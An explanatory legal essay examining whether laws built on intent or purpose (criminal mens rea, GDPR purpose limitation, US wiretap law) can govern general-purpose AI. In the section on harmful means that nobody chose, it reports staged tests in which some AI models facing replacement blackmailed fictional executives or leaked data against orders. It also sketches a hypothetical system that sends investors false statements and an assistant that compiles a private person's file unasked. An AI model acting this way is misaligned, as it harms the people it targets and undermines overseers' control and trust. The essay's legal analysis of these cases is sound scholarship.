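# Can laws that depend on intent or purpose govern general-purpose AI?

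## What intent tests ask, and how an AI system's purpose can be unclear

Many laws apply to an act only if the person behind it had a certain state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Someone who knowingly takes a stranger's coat to keep it is a thief, for example, but someone who mistakes it for their own is not. A rule of this kind is an intent test, which depends on what someone aimed at, knew or targeted. Intent tests are most familiar from criminal law, but they also appear in rules on privacy, trade and state surveillance. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that these doctrines developed on the assumption that only humans act intentionally. General-purpose AI models strain that assumption. Such a model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build it into products that its developer did not design. Some of those products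 are AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps using tools such as a web browser, and sometimes take steps that nobody asked for.

Suppose a purchasing clerk at a furniture firm types "find out about this supplier" into the firm's AI assistant. The supplier is a small joinery with a single owner. The assistant finds little in the company registers, so it searches for the owner and collects a home address, a divorce judgment, an old bankruptcy, and photographs from a daughter's school play. Twenty minutes later, the clerk has an eleven-page file on a private person.

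The clerk (the user) wanted to know whether the joinery would deliver on time. The software company that sells the assistant (the deployer) wanted to offer purchasing departments a research tool. The developer, which had trained the underlying model a year earlier, had never heard of the clerk or the joinery. The case is invented, but whether anyone in it broke a real law could well depend on which of them, if any, intended the file to be created.

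### Four states of mind

American lawyers mostly take their terms for states of mind from the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, first produced this model statute in 1962 for states to copy. Many states adopted at least part of it, but Congress did not. Foster's *Mens Rea* (2021) reports that a federal commission once counted 78 different terms for states of mind in the main criminal title of the US Code alone, compared with four in the Model Penal Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates those four with the example of a patron's glass on a crowded rooftop after a baseball game. The last column below applies the same four levels to the clerk.

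| State of mind | What the Code requires for a result | The glass on the rooftop | The file on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | The patron throws the glass at a rival fan, hoping to hit | The clerk wants private details about the owner and asks for them |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The patron drops it on the crowd, sure that it will hit someone, without that being the main goal | The clerk has no interest in the owner but has seen that such requests always produce a personal file |
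| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The patron sets it on the ledge, aware that it may well fall on someone | The clerk knows there is a serious risk of a personal file and runs the request anyway |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | The patron sets it on the ledge without a thought | The clerk never considers the risk, though a reasonable clerk would |

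Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Unlike the other levels, negligence is an objective standard. It compares a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the person was thinking. Proof of a higher level always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and where a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness by default. A small class of "strict liability" offences, many involving things like explosives and toxic substances, requires no guilty mind.

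The Code also attaches a state of mind to each element of an offence separately. Foster's example is an offence of knowingly killing a house pigeon. Unless the statute plainly provides otherwise, the prosecutor has to show that the accused knew both that they were killing something and that it was a house pigeon. Similarly, the clerk could know that the assistant is compiling a file without knowing that the file concerns a person and not a company.

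### Specific intent, wilful blindness and substantial certainty

Some offences require specific intent, which is an aim beyond the act itself. In larceny, the textbook case, the thief must take someone's property and also intend to deprive the owner of it permanently. Battery at common law required only an intent to apply force, not an intent to injure. A law against compiling a personal file *with intent to harass* would require specific intent, so it would not cover the clerk, who meant only to run a search. Courts have also used "specific intent" in other senses. *Solving General and Specific Intent* warns that the choice of definition can practically decide a case, and proposes that courts translate the old terms into those of the Code.

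A clerk who sets out to harass the owner has the forbidden purpose even if the motive is loyalty to the firm. Under the Code, a conditional purpose also counts as purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. In Foster's example, someone who takes property intending to keep it unless they win the lottery still commits larceny. By the same reasoning, a clerk who types "if they deliver late again, dig up something to frighten the owner with" probably already has a purpose to frighten.

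Courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a US Supreme Court patent case, the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha had copied SEB's deep fryer from a model sold abroad, which had no US patent markings. It hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The patent rule required knowledge, and the court found enough evidence of it under the doctrine of wilful blindness. The doctrine requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough. The Model Penal Code requires less, since awareness of a high probability is enough unless the person actually believes the fact is untrue.

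The difference between the two versions would matter to the deployer of the purchasing assistant. If its managers strongly suspect that the product builds files on private people and switch off the logs to avoid finding out, they look much like Pentalpha. If they have the same suspicion but never open the logs, the Supreme Court's test probably would not cover them, but the Code's would.

Tort law, the part of private law that deals with compensation for wrongs, also extends intent to results that a person knows are substantially certain to follow, even if the person doesn't want them. In the Supreme Court of Washington's *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a boy of five years and nine months had moved a lawn chair, and Ruth Garratt, on her way to sit in it, fell and broke her hip. The trial judge accepted that the boy had meant neither harm nor a prank, and dismissed her claim. The higher court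 sent the case back to determine whether he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. If he did, he had the intent that battery requires, whatever he wished. Awareness of even "a very grave risk" would not be enough. The Model Penal Code instead classes awareness that a result is practically certain as knowledge and reserves "intentionally" for purpose, so a person can intend a result in tort without intending it under a criminal statute built on the Code.

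Certainty is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear whether a developer must be certain of harm to a particular person or only that someone will be harmed. *Garratt* concerned one chair and one woman, so the Washington court did not have to decide this. The developer of a model that handles millions of requests a day may be practically certain that some user will receive a file like the clerk's, and still know nothing of this clerk or this owner. If that general knowledge is enough, the developer of any popular model intends a great many harms, but if it is not, a company can be sure that its product will injure people without legally intending any of the injuries.

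### Three things that laws call purpose

So far purpose has meant an actor's aim. Legislators also write rules about design purpose, meaning what a product is for. A provision of US patent law quoted in the *Global-Tech* opinion makes it unlawful to sell a component while knowing it to be specially made or adapted for infringement. It exempts "a staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". The exemption depends on the article and its other uses, not on the buyer's plans. A general-purpose model is close to the extreme case of a staple article, because it has substantial lawful uses almost by definition. A product that a deployer builds on the same model and tunes to find people who are in hiding may not resemble a staple article.

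A third group of laws depends on whether someone targeted a particular person or group. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted a statute that sets a 15-year minimum sentence for certain armed offenders with three earlier violent felonies. The statute defines a violent felony partly by the use of force "against the person of another". Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read "against" as requiring that the offender direct the force at another individual. A driver who steers at a hated neighbour meets this test, as does a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going, though he would have preferred a clear road. A driver who recklessly runs a stop sign and hits someone does not. Targeting in this sense requires only that the actor know a victim is in the way, not that he wish to harm them.

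Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the phrase merely separates crimes against people from crimes against property. In his view, someone who speeds through a neighbourhood at 80 miles an hour and paralyses a child has plainly used force against her. Justice Thomas cast the fifth vote for the result on a different ground, so Justice Kagan's account of "against" did not have majority support. The meaning of targeting is therefore open to dispute even with human drivers.

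In the joinery case, these senses lead to different results. The clerk's aim was a reliable delivery date and the assistant was designed for business research, yet the searches focused on one named individual. A law that depends on aim or design purpose probably does not cover the file, while one that depends on targeting might, but only if a search can count as somebody's targeting when no human directed it at the owner.

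### Why laws depend on intent

The oldest reason for considering intent despite these difficulties, and not only harm, is to assign blame. The Congressional Research Service says the mental element of a crime limits punishment to the culpable and helps determine how serious the offence is. The same falling glass can be a serious offence, a lesser one or none, depending on the person's state of mind. Gervais and Nay see assigning blame as one of several functions of intent, and they treat legal intent in general as a tool for assigning responsibility, not a description of anyone's inner life.

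Intent tests also spare innocent conduct. When a federal criminal statute is silent about state of mind, Foster explains, courts ordinarily presume whatever mental state is necessary to separate wrongful acts from "otherwise innocent conduct". The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, put the point in terms of liberty. A rule that ignores what people actually thought will frighten some of them out of doing lawful and even valuable things. Their example is *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the Supreme Court required prosecutors of online threats to prove that the speaker understood the threatening character of the words, because people unsure where the line runs would otherwise censor themselves. (Ayres and Balkin do not extend this protection to AI programs, which on their view have no intentions and no liberty to protect.)

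Intent tests also suit dual-use things, such as crowbars and public registers of company directors, which have both lawful and harmful uses. With an intent test, the law can punish a burglar without banning crowbars. This may be the strongest reason to use intent tests for general-purpose AI, since a ban on every model that can compile a file on the joinery's owner would also ban models that can check a supplier's accounts.

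### When nobody's purpose fits

Sorting by intent requires a purpose, and a general-purpose model may not have one at the time that matters. The Law Commission of England and Wales (2025), in *AI and the Law*, observes that machine learning systems are not tied to one task. A few organisations develop the largest models, and other companies then fine-tune them (train them further on narrower material) or build them into their own software. During training, the developer has only the loose aim of making a capable model that customers will pay for. It may know that some customers will research companies, and that this research will turn up information about people. The deployer supplies a definite purpose months later, and the clerk supplies a more specific one. An inquiry into intent at the training stage will therefore find very little, and the purpose it finds at the point of use will not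 be the developer's.

In other cases, there are several purposes at once. The clerk may want to vet the joinery and also hope to find something embarrassing to use in the price negotiations. The deployer runs the search to serve its customer and perhaps keeps a copy to improve the product. The developer might receive the same request and scan it for signs of abuse. The Code's wording requires that the forbidden result be a conscious object, but not that it be the only or main one. On that reading, a clerk who wants both leverage and a delivery date has the purpose of getting leverage. The same clerk might not violate a rule that depended on the main purpose. The deployer does not acquire the clerk's aim by running the search, but under a knowledge standard it would matter whether anyone there knew of that aim.

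The hardest cases are those in which an agent arrives at a harmful means that no person chose, as the purchasing assistant did when it could find nothing more in the company registers. The Law Commission describes a more alarming example, from tests in which an AI developer gave 16 advanced models email access and simple tasks inside a simulated business. The models then received information that the company planned to replace them or that its objectives had changed. Some of them blackmailed fictional executives or leaked sensitive information to fictional competitors, even when expressly ordered not to. Because the situations were staged, they are evidence that such conduct is possible but little evidence of how common it is. If it happened in a real office, the user would have asked only for routine work, and the deployer might have expressly forbidden blackmail. The developer would know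 of the risk from the test results, which could amount to recklessness if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. It would not amount to purpose, and it would amount to knowledge only if the blackmail was practically certain.

In English law, section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime, subject to further conditions, to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly in order to induce someone to enter into certain agreements. The Law Commission imagines a company that hands all its communications with investors to an autonomous AI system. The system learns that false statements bring in more agreements and begins to send them, and no human reads the messages before they go out. The Commission explains that the offence depends on whether the relevant person had the knowledge, not whether the AI system did. The system has no legal personality, so nobody can prosecute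 it. The company generally has a guilty mind only if the law can attribute a human being's state of mind to it, and no employee knew the statements were false.

The Commission calls the possible result a "liability gap", but adds that a gap is not always a defect, since people also cause harm for which nobody is liable. In the investor case, the company may still have been reckless if someone whose mind counts as the company's saw the danger of false statements and let the system run anyway. Under that test, a director who never wondered how the system was winning over so many investors is in a safer legal position than one who asked, received a worrying answer and did nothing.

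## Data protection law: training a model before its uses are known

The developer of the purchasing assistant trained its model with only a loose aim, which would give a criminal court little to examine. European data protection law, however, requires an organisation to have a definite purpose before it processes personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person. This rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018 and which the UK has kept in its own version. Anyone who copies a large part of the public web to train a model processes a great deal of personal data. The developer therefore has to state a purpose when it may not yet know what the model will be for.

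### A purpose declared in advance

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and it may not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, explains that a purpose is specified if the organisation defines it as soon as the project starts, explicit if people can know and understand it, and legitimate if it fits the organisation's tasks. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

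The GDPR's purpose rule is an unusual kind of intent test because the controller must state its purpose first, and a regulator can then compare what it did with what it stated. A criminal court has to work out afterwards what a thief intended. Under the GDPR, a shop that collects phone numbers to arrange deliveries and then uses them to sell insurance can break the rule without a guilty mind. The weakness is that the controller writes the statement itself and has an obvious reason to make it broad.

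Many of the regulation's other duties depend on the stated purpose. In one of the CNIL's examples, an organisation photographs trains with passengers on board to train an algorithm that measures crowding. Counting passengers probably doesn't require recognisable faces, so the duty of data minimisation (to use only the data needed for the purpose) is a reason to blur them. The organisation can tell passengers why it is photographing them, and it can delete the pictures once the algorithm counts accurately. If the stated purpose were "improving AI", nobody could say that faces were unnecessary, the explanation would tell passengers almost nothing, and there would be no obvious time to delete the pictures.

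The controller also needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent. Developers can't ask everyone who has written something online, so they often rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators agree on common positions, explains how this works for AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The controller's interest must be lawful, precisely articulated and real, not speculative. The controller must need the personal data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way of doing so. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the controller's interest.

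A vague purpose makes each step harder to apply. The EDPB says that processing is not necessary if the developer could achieve its aim with a model that involves no personal data, but no one can check this without knowing the aim. It is also hard to weigh a benefit against someone's privacy if the benefit is only "better AI". Legally, this vagueness should count against the developer, because the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate their own compliance, but in practice it may help the developer until a regulator asks for evidence.

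### When data may serve a second purpose

The GDPR does not forbid all reuse. Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one:

- the link between the two purposes
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
- the nature of the data, for example whether it concerns health
- the possible consequences for the person
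- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The controller can skip this comparison if the person consents to the new purpose or certain laws permit it. Article 5(1)(b) also treats reuse for scientific research and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the compatibility test in *Digi* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customer data into a test database after a server fault. It kept the copy for well over a year, until an ethical hacker got into it and told the company. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi. The court thought that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with Digi's original purpose of supplying its subscribers, because faults can harm the service they pay for. But Digi could not keep the copy after the tests, when it no longer needed the data for them. The case suggests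 that technical reuse is fairly safe legally when it serves the customers whose data the company holds. Training a general-purpose model usually has no such close connection to the people in the data.

### What counts as a purpose for a general-purpose model

When a model's uses are not yet known, the three bodies below accept a description of the model in place of a description of its use. Regulators could instead have concluded that such a model has no specified purpose, and that training it on personal data is therefore unlawful.

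The EDPB is the least exact, expecting "a certain degree of detail" about each stage of development. It says some context should be clear even where the final use is not. A developer could describe the type of model, its expected functions, whether it is for internal use or sale, and whether the main aim is research or commerce. The EDPB leaves the analysis of compatibility under Article 6(4) to the national regulators, so its opinion doesn't settle when a company may reuse old data for training.

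The CNIL says the developer must at least name the type of system, such as a large language model, and list the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. In its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation text and not final guidance, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats collecting web data, developing a model and developing an application as three separate purposes, even if one company does all of them. The ICO acknowledges that the earlier purposes are harder to define, but still expects a developer to consider what the model will be able to do and what kinds of deployment it could lead to.

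| Regulator | What the description must contain | Example of enough | Example of too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB | Some detail, and how it informs the purpose | Model type, expected functions and known context of deployment | No example given |
| CNIL | Type of system and foreseeable capabilities | A language model that answers questions, drafts and translates text, writes code and classifies text | "Development of a generative AI model" |
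| ICO | A separate, specific purpose for each stage | No model wording given; the developer should consider possible deployments and functions | Processing data to develop "a generative AI model" |

The French approach is workable because a developer can list a model's capabilities without predicting how customers will use it. But it changes the meaning of "purpose". A list of capabilities is closer to a capability test than to an intent test, because it doesn't record what anyone wants the model for. It also excludes very little. The wording that the CNIL accepts for a language model ends in "etc." and includes text classification, which covers sorting spam, complaints and job applicants.

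The CNIL also recommends that developers name the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, state which functions the design excludes, and say as far as possible how others may use the system. People would learn much more from these additions than from the mandatory part, but a purpose can be valid without them.

### From a shoe shop to a hiring tool

Suppose an online shoe shop keeps customers' chats with its support staff. One customer writes that her boots are late and that she needs them because she is learning to walk again after a hip operation. The shop's purpose, answering customers, is specific and easy to understand, and there is nothing wrong with collecting the chats.

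The shop now wants to use the chats for AI. It could train its own support bot on them, or give them to a developer of general-purpose models in return for a discount. The two plans look quite different under Article 6(4).

| Factor | The shop's own support bot | The developer's general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, since both help shoe customers | Thin, since the model may never deal with shoes |
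| Context and relationship | The customer chose to deal with the shop | The customer has never dealt with the developer |
| Nature of the data | Orders and addresses, with occasional health details | The same data in the hands of a second company |
| Consequences | Limited and fairly predictable | Dependent on uses that nobody has chosen yet |
| Safeguards | The shop can remove names and delete old chats | The shop can remove names first but then loses control |

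The bot probably passes, at least if the shop deals with the health details, and the handover probably fails. The fourth factor is the hardest to apply to a general-purpose model, because the consequences for the customer depend on products that don't exist yet. The EDPB faces the same difficulty when it weighs legitimate interests. It suggests that regulators consider whether the developer has put controls in place against misuse, such as phishing and deepfakes. Regulators would then be assessing safeguards instead of purpose, which seems sensible, though a control against phishing doesn't help a customer who objects to a lawful use.

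The EDPB says that a line about AI training in a privacy policy is not enough by itself for people to reasonably expect such training. The ICO considers what the person could reasonably expect when the processing of their data began, so a line the shop added afterwards would come too late for the old chats.

The shop might instead call the handover "product improvement", a reason companies often give for reusing recorded phone calls. The EDPB reports that in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice would not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override the interests of Meta's users, given the scale of the processing, its impact on them and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. The shop processes far less data than Meta, but its customers would be at least as unlikely to expect the handover.

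The hip operation causes a further problem because the GDPR prohibits processing health data and some other sensitive categories unless one of a few exceptions applies. According to a passage the EDPB quotes from the same judgment, if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A developer that collects millions of unsorted chats could hardly avoid this rule.

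Suppose the shop hands over the chats anyway and nobody complains. The developer is now a controller too, and must define its own purpose and find its own legal basis. It gives its purpose as developing a language model that answers questions and drafts, translates and classifies text. It replaces names and email addresses with invented ones, which the EDPB considers particularly suitable when the actual details don't matter, as in training a language model. It also offers people a way to object. If the developer's interest is real and the safeguards are good, its use of the chats could be lawful, although the shop's handover probably was not.

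Two years later, a recruitment software company builds a hiring tool on the model to rank applicants by their cover letters. Purpose limitation works well for the applicants, because the company has a precise purpose and is responsible for how it processes their data. It does much less for the shop's customer, whose complaint about late boots helped to build the tool. Ranking letters is a form of text classification, which the developer listed, and the ICO would treat the hiring tool as a new purpose with its own assessment. But unless the model still contains the customer's personal data, no later assessment has to compare screening job applicants with her reason for writing to the shop.

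### If the model counts as anonymous

Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to reflect statistical patterns in the data, rather than storing the data as a list of records. The EDPB notes that personal information may still remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that researchers have extracted some from certain models. It therefore rejects the view that a trained model is always anonymous and asks regulators to decide case by case.

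A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract training data about a person directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get that data. A model that anyone can query must withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can use. Tests showing that a model resists known attacks don't show that it would resist others. The developer must document its tests and design choices.

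If the model still contains the shoe shop customer's personal data, the recruitment company processes that data when it runs the tool. The EDPB says regulators should then ask whether the company appropriately checked that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully. The check should cover the source of the data and any finding of an infringement by a regulator or court, and it should be more thorough where the use carries greater risks. This is stricter than a test of actual knowledge, because a deployer that never asks where its model came from has failed to make the check. The director in the previous section was in a safer position for never asking how the AI system won over investors.

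The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model if that operation involves no personal data, and that unlawful training should not then affect the operation. The GDPR still covers the applicants' letters, but its rules about the customer's data do not apply to the model, so the purpose for which her data was collected, answering a question about boots, does not limit what anyone does with the model.

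Regulators can still act against the developer for the training itself. They may fine it, order it to erase some or all of the dataset or, where proportionate, order it to erase the model. The EDPB says they may consider whether a measure is technically and financially feasible, so they seem unlikely to order the erasure of a widely used and expensive model except in a serious case.

Anonymity only protects people from having private information traced to them. It prevents a recruiter from learning about the customer's hip operation, but it gives the customer no say over what others build with her words and does not help an applicant who is turned down for a job because of a model trained for another purpose.

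### Attaching the purpose to the model

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier regard this as a gap in EU law. In *Updating purpose limitation for AI* (2025), they propose moving purpose limitation from the data to the model. Whoever trains a model would have to define its purpose, and the law would restrict its use to that purpose, even if the training data was anonymous. They are mainly concerned about secondary use, in which a model or an anonymised dataset is reused in a harmful setting such as insurance risk scoring or the automated screening of job applicants.

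The proposal is easy to apply to a narrow model. If a hospital trains a model to detect signs of depression in recorded speech, "supporting diagnosis" is a clear purpose, and an employer who runs the model on job interviews is acting outside it. The employer would be in breach even if no patient's voice could be recovered from the model and the applicants never appeared in the training data. The proposal would extend purpose limitation, which now protects people whose data is collected, to people on whom the model is used.

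One objection is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose to specify. Its developer sells it because customers can use it for things the developer never considered.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal implies that a purpose is a limit the trainer has a duty to set, not a fact to discover in the model, so a developer whose model has no purpose has failed in that duty. This answers the objection logically, but it leaves the developer with two unattractive options. It can write a list as long as the one the CNIL accepts, but then the limit excludes almost nothing and the hiring tool is still allowed. Or it can write a short list, but then it no longer has a general-purpose model to sell, and a charity can use the model to simplify benefit forms only if that use is on the list.

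A list of forbidden uses might work better than a list of permitted ones. A developer that trained on customer chats could rule out decisions about jobs, credit and insurance, and leave the rest open. The CNIL comes close to this when it recommends stating which functions the design excludes and suggests that the licence should disclose risks. The restriction would have to bind deployers as well as the developer, because a developer that has published its model for download can't supervise what people do with it. But such a rule would be a ban on certain uses and would depend much less on why anyone trained the model. The EU AI Act already attaches many of its duties to a system's "intended purpose".

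### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators are considering changes in the other direction. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would state that a company may pursue the "development and operation" of an AI system as a legitimate interest, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025).

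According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the package also directly changes purpose limitation by amending the rule on further processing in Article 5(1)(b). Controllers would not need to apply the compatibility factors of Article 6(4) to further processing for scientific research. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed that clarification in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026).

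Much would then depend on what counts as research. The CNIL currently expects private research to be new, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic and reproducible. A company that trains a commercial model and keeps its methods secret would struggle to show that its work is reproducible. Under a looser definition, AI companies could reuse old data in the name of research without comparing the new purpose with the original one. The two European bodies want references to innovation and commercial interests kept out of the definition of research, according to *EU regulators issue opinion on revisions of GDPR and other data laws* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

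The EDPB and EDPS thought a new article on legitimate interests unnecessary because the EDPB's 2024 opinion had already confirmed that developers can rely on that basis. The member states at first opposed the article outright in their compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, however, they agreed on a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88bis, which they announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

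None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). It can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that. In early October, Parliament's political camps were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

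The effect of Article 88bis is disputed. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), by the German trade publication KIberblick, describes the article as largely writing down what developers already do. They would not need consent, but they would still have to balance their interests against those of the people concerned, take protective measures and respect the right to object. The privacy campaign group noyb reads the same text as a nearly unlimited permission. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the law would presume an overriding interest whenever a company processes data "in the context of AI", including chats and social media posts from decades ago.

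noyb probably overstates the legal change if the balancing test survives, as KIberblick says it does. A legal basis also doesn't make a new purpose compatible with an old one, so on its face the article would not excuse the shoe shop from comparing its two purposes. But the campaigners have identified a real tension. "In the context of AI" is about as informative as the descriptions that the CNIL and the ICO reject as too vague. Strictly, an interest is the broad benefit that a controller seeks and a purpose is its specific aim, so regulators could accept the first and still demand the second. Once a statute has named AI development as an interest worth protecting, though, developers will find it easier to argue that no more detail is necessary.

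The Council's text would also add an intent test. According to KIberblick, sensitive data, such as the detail about the hip operation, could remain in training data only incidentally and as a residue, and companies could not collect it deliberately. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would relieve developers of the strict rule about mixed datasets, but it raises a difficulty familiar from criminal law. A developer that takes in millions of support chats knows that some of them mention illnesses, even if it does not want that information. Someone will have to decide whether this knowledge makes the collection deliberate.

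Under another proposed article, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind it. If the shoe shop replaced its customers' names with codes and removed other identifying details, the developer might be able to train on the chats without the GDPR applying to it. The shop would still need to justify handing over the chats, because it can match the codes to its customers. If the developer passed the chats to a company that could also match the codes to customers, the chats would become personal data again.

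## Wiretap law: AI tools that listen to calls and meetings

The United States has no general federal equivalent of purpose limitation, so an American company that wants to train AI on its customers' phone calls has more reason to worry about wiretap law, which legislators wrote with telephone lines and hidden listeners in mind. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the easiest training data to get is what customers already send through a product, such as calls and meeting transcripts. Plaintiffs argue that a company which takes this data without telling everyone in the conversation is eavesdropping. Bleicher and Landis's *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026) reports such claims over voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants.

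Plaintiffs typically seek $10,000 per person under the federal wiretap statute and $5,000 under California's. Maatman, Donoho and colleagues note in *Fifth Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Adtech Class Action On Narrow Grounds* that even a midsize company can face claims for millions or billions of dollars. Both statutes contain intent tests, but they use them differently.

### Federal law: intending to listen and intending to do wrong

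The federal Wiretap Act prohibits the intentional interception of phone calls, spoken conversations and electronic messages, as well as the sale of devices made for secret listening. Interception is intentional if the person meant to intercept, whatever their reason. Someone who deliberately taps a line for a kind reason therefore intercepts intentionally, but a technician who connects to the wrong line by mistake does not.

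An AI tool built to record easily meets this first intent test. But the Act allows interception if one party to the conversation does it or consents to it in advance. A journalist can therefore secretly record her own interview, or let an assistant record it for her, without breaking the federal statute.

Under section 2511(2)(d) of Title 18 of the US Code, one party's consent is no defence for someone who listens in or records "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". Lawyers call this the crime-tort exception, and it requires specific intent. Blackmail is the usual example. A man may lawfully record his own call with a business partner, unless he plans to use the recording to extort money.

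### When the purpose is to make money

Most companies that record people do it to sell something rather than to commit a crime such as blackmail, and courts disagree about whether a commercial aim keeps a company outside the exception. The leading cases concern hospital websites, but the same question arises when an AI company records a meeting to improve its product.

Debra Goulart used the website of Cape Cod Healthcare, a non-profit hospital group in Massachusetts, to read about recovery from a knee replacement and to check biopsy results. She then began seeing advertisements about knee pain. According to her complaint, the group had installed Facebook and Google tracking code that sent the two companies details of patients' visits to the site, in return for advertising tools and statistics. She and another patient argued that disclosing their health information was a tort and also a crime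 under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and that the hospital had therefore intercepted their messages for a forbidden purpose.

In *Goulart v. Cape Cod Healthcare, Inc* (2025), Judge Stearns dismissed the federal claim. He required facts showing that the intent to commit a crime or tort was the hospital's "primary motivation" or a "determinative factor" in its decision, but the complaint described a hospital that wanted better marketing.

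Another federal court in Massachusetts reached a similar result in *Progin v. UMass Memorial Health Care* in March 2026. The lawyer Wen reports that the court accepted that the hospitals might have deliberately installed the trackers, and even deliberately disclosed information, but still dismissed the wiretap claim. It was not enough that the hospitals had *knowingly* committed a crime or tort, or that one was a side effect of the interception. On this view, a hospital could knowingly break HIPAA for advertising and still be protected by one-party consent. The Model Penal Code makes the same distinction between purpose and knowledge.

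In January 2026, Judge Illston in California took a broader view in *Semien v. PubMatic* and *Krzyzek v. OpenX*. The defendants ran advertising platforms and allegedly used code on other companies' websites to collect the addresses of pages people visited, their searches and the content they read. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception* reports that she found the plaintiffs had adequately alleged intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of offensively intruding on someone's private affairs, and that she considered this tort enough to trigger the exception. She was ruling only on the complaints, so neither company has been found liable.

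The *2025 Year in Review* from the law firm WilmerHale sorts the federal decisions into three readings of the exception. The table shows how each reading applies to a hospital that shares patient data.

| Reading | What the company must have aimed to do | Result for a hospital that shares patient data for advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful act | Do something that is in fact a crime or tort | The exception applies if the disclosure is unlawful, even if the hospital only wanted revenue |
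| Unlawful motive | Commit a crime or tort as such | The exception does not apply if the hospital only wanted better marketing |
| Separate wrong | Commit a further crime or tort after the interception | The exception does not apply if the tracker captures and discloses the data in one step |

The unlawful-act reading seems more convincing than the unlawful-motive reading. A pickpocket who steals to pay the rent still has the purpose of stealing, and hardly anyone commits a crime just for the sake of breaking the law. One court quoted by WilmerHale wrote that legitimate objectives "like increasing revenue" do not protect a company that commits crimes or torts in pursuing them. Another court thought that requiring an unlawful motive would add a state-of-mind requirement that Congress had left out.

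Defendants have a better argument for requiring a wrong separate from the interception. If the interception itself counts as the tort, a plaintiff can treat almost any secret recording as made for a tortious purpose, and one-party consent protects very little. In *Nichols v. PeaceHealth* (2026), a federal court in Washington state required a separate wrong, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026). Judge Stearns also doubted that Goulart had identified a separate wrong, because the tracker allegedly captured and disclosed her data at the same moment.

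Appeals courts may soon narrow the disagreement. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, heard arguments in *Goulart* on 6 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *'Purpose' Targeted by First Circuit in Wiretapping Oral Argument* (2026) reports that the judges asked the hospital's lawyer sceptical questions. Those questions may be a good sign for the patients, though judges often test the side they end up supporting. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the appeal, *Goulart v. Cape Cod Healthcare, Inc* (2025).

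The Seventh Circuit faces the same issue in *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health*, where the privacy group EPIC (2026) has filed a brief supporting the patients' reading. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit revived a case about an online seller of prescription glasses, but Maatman and colleagues note that the court did not address the seller's purpose.

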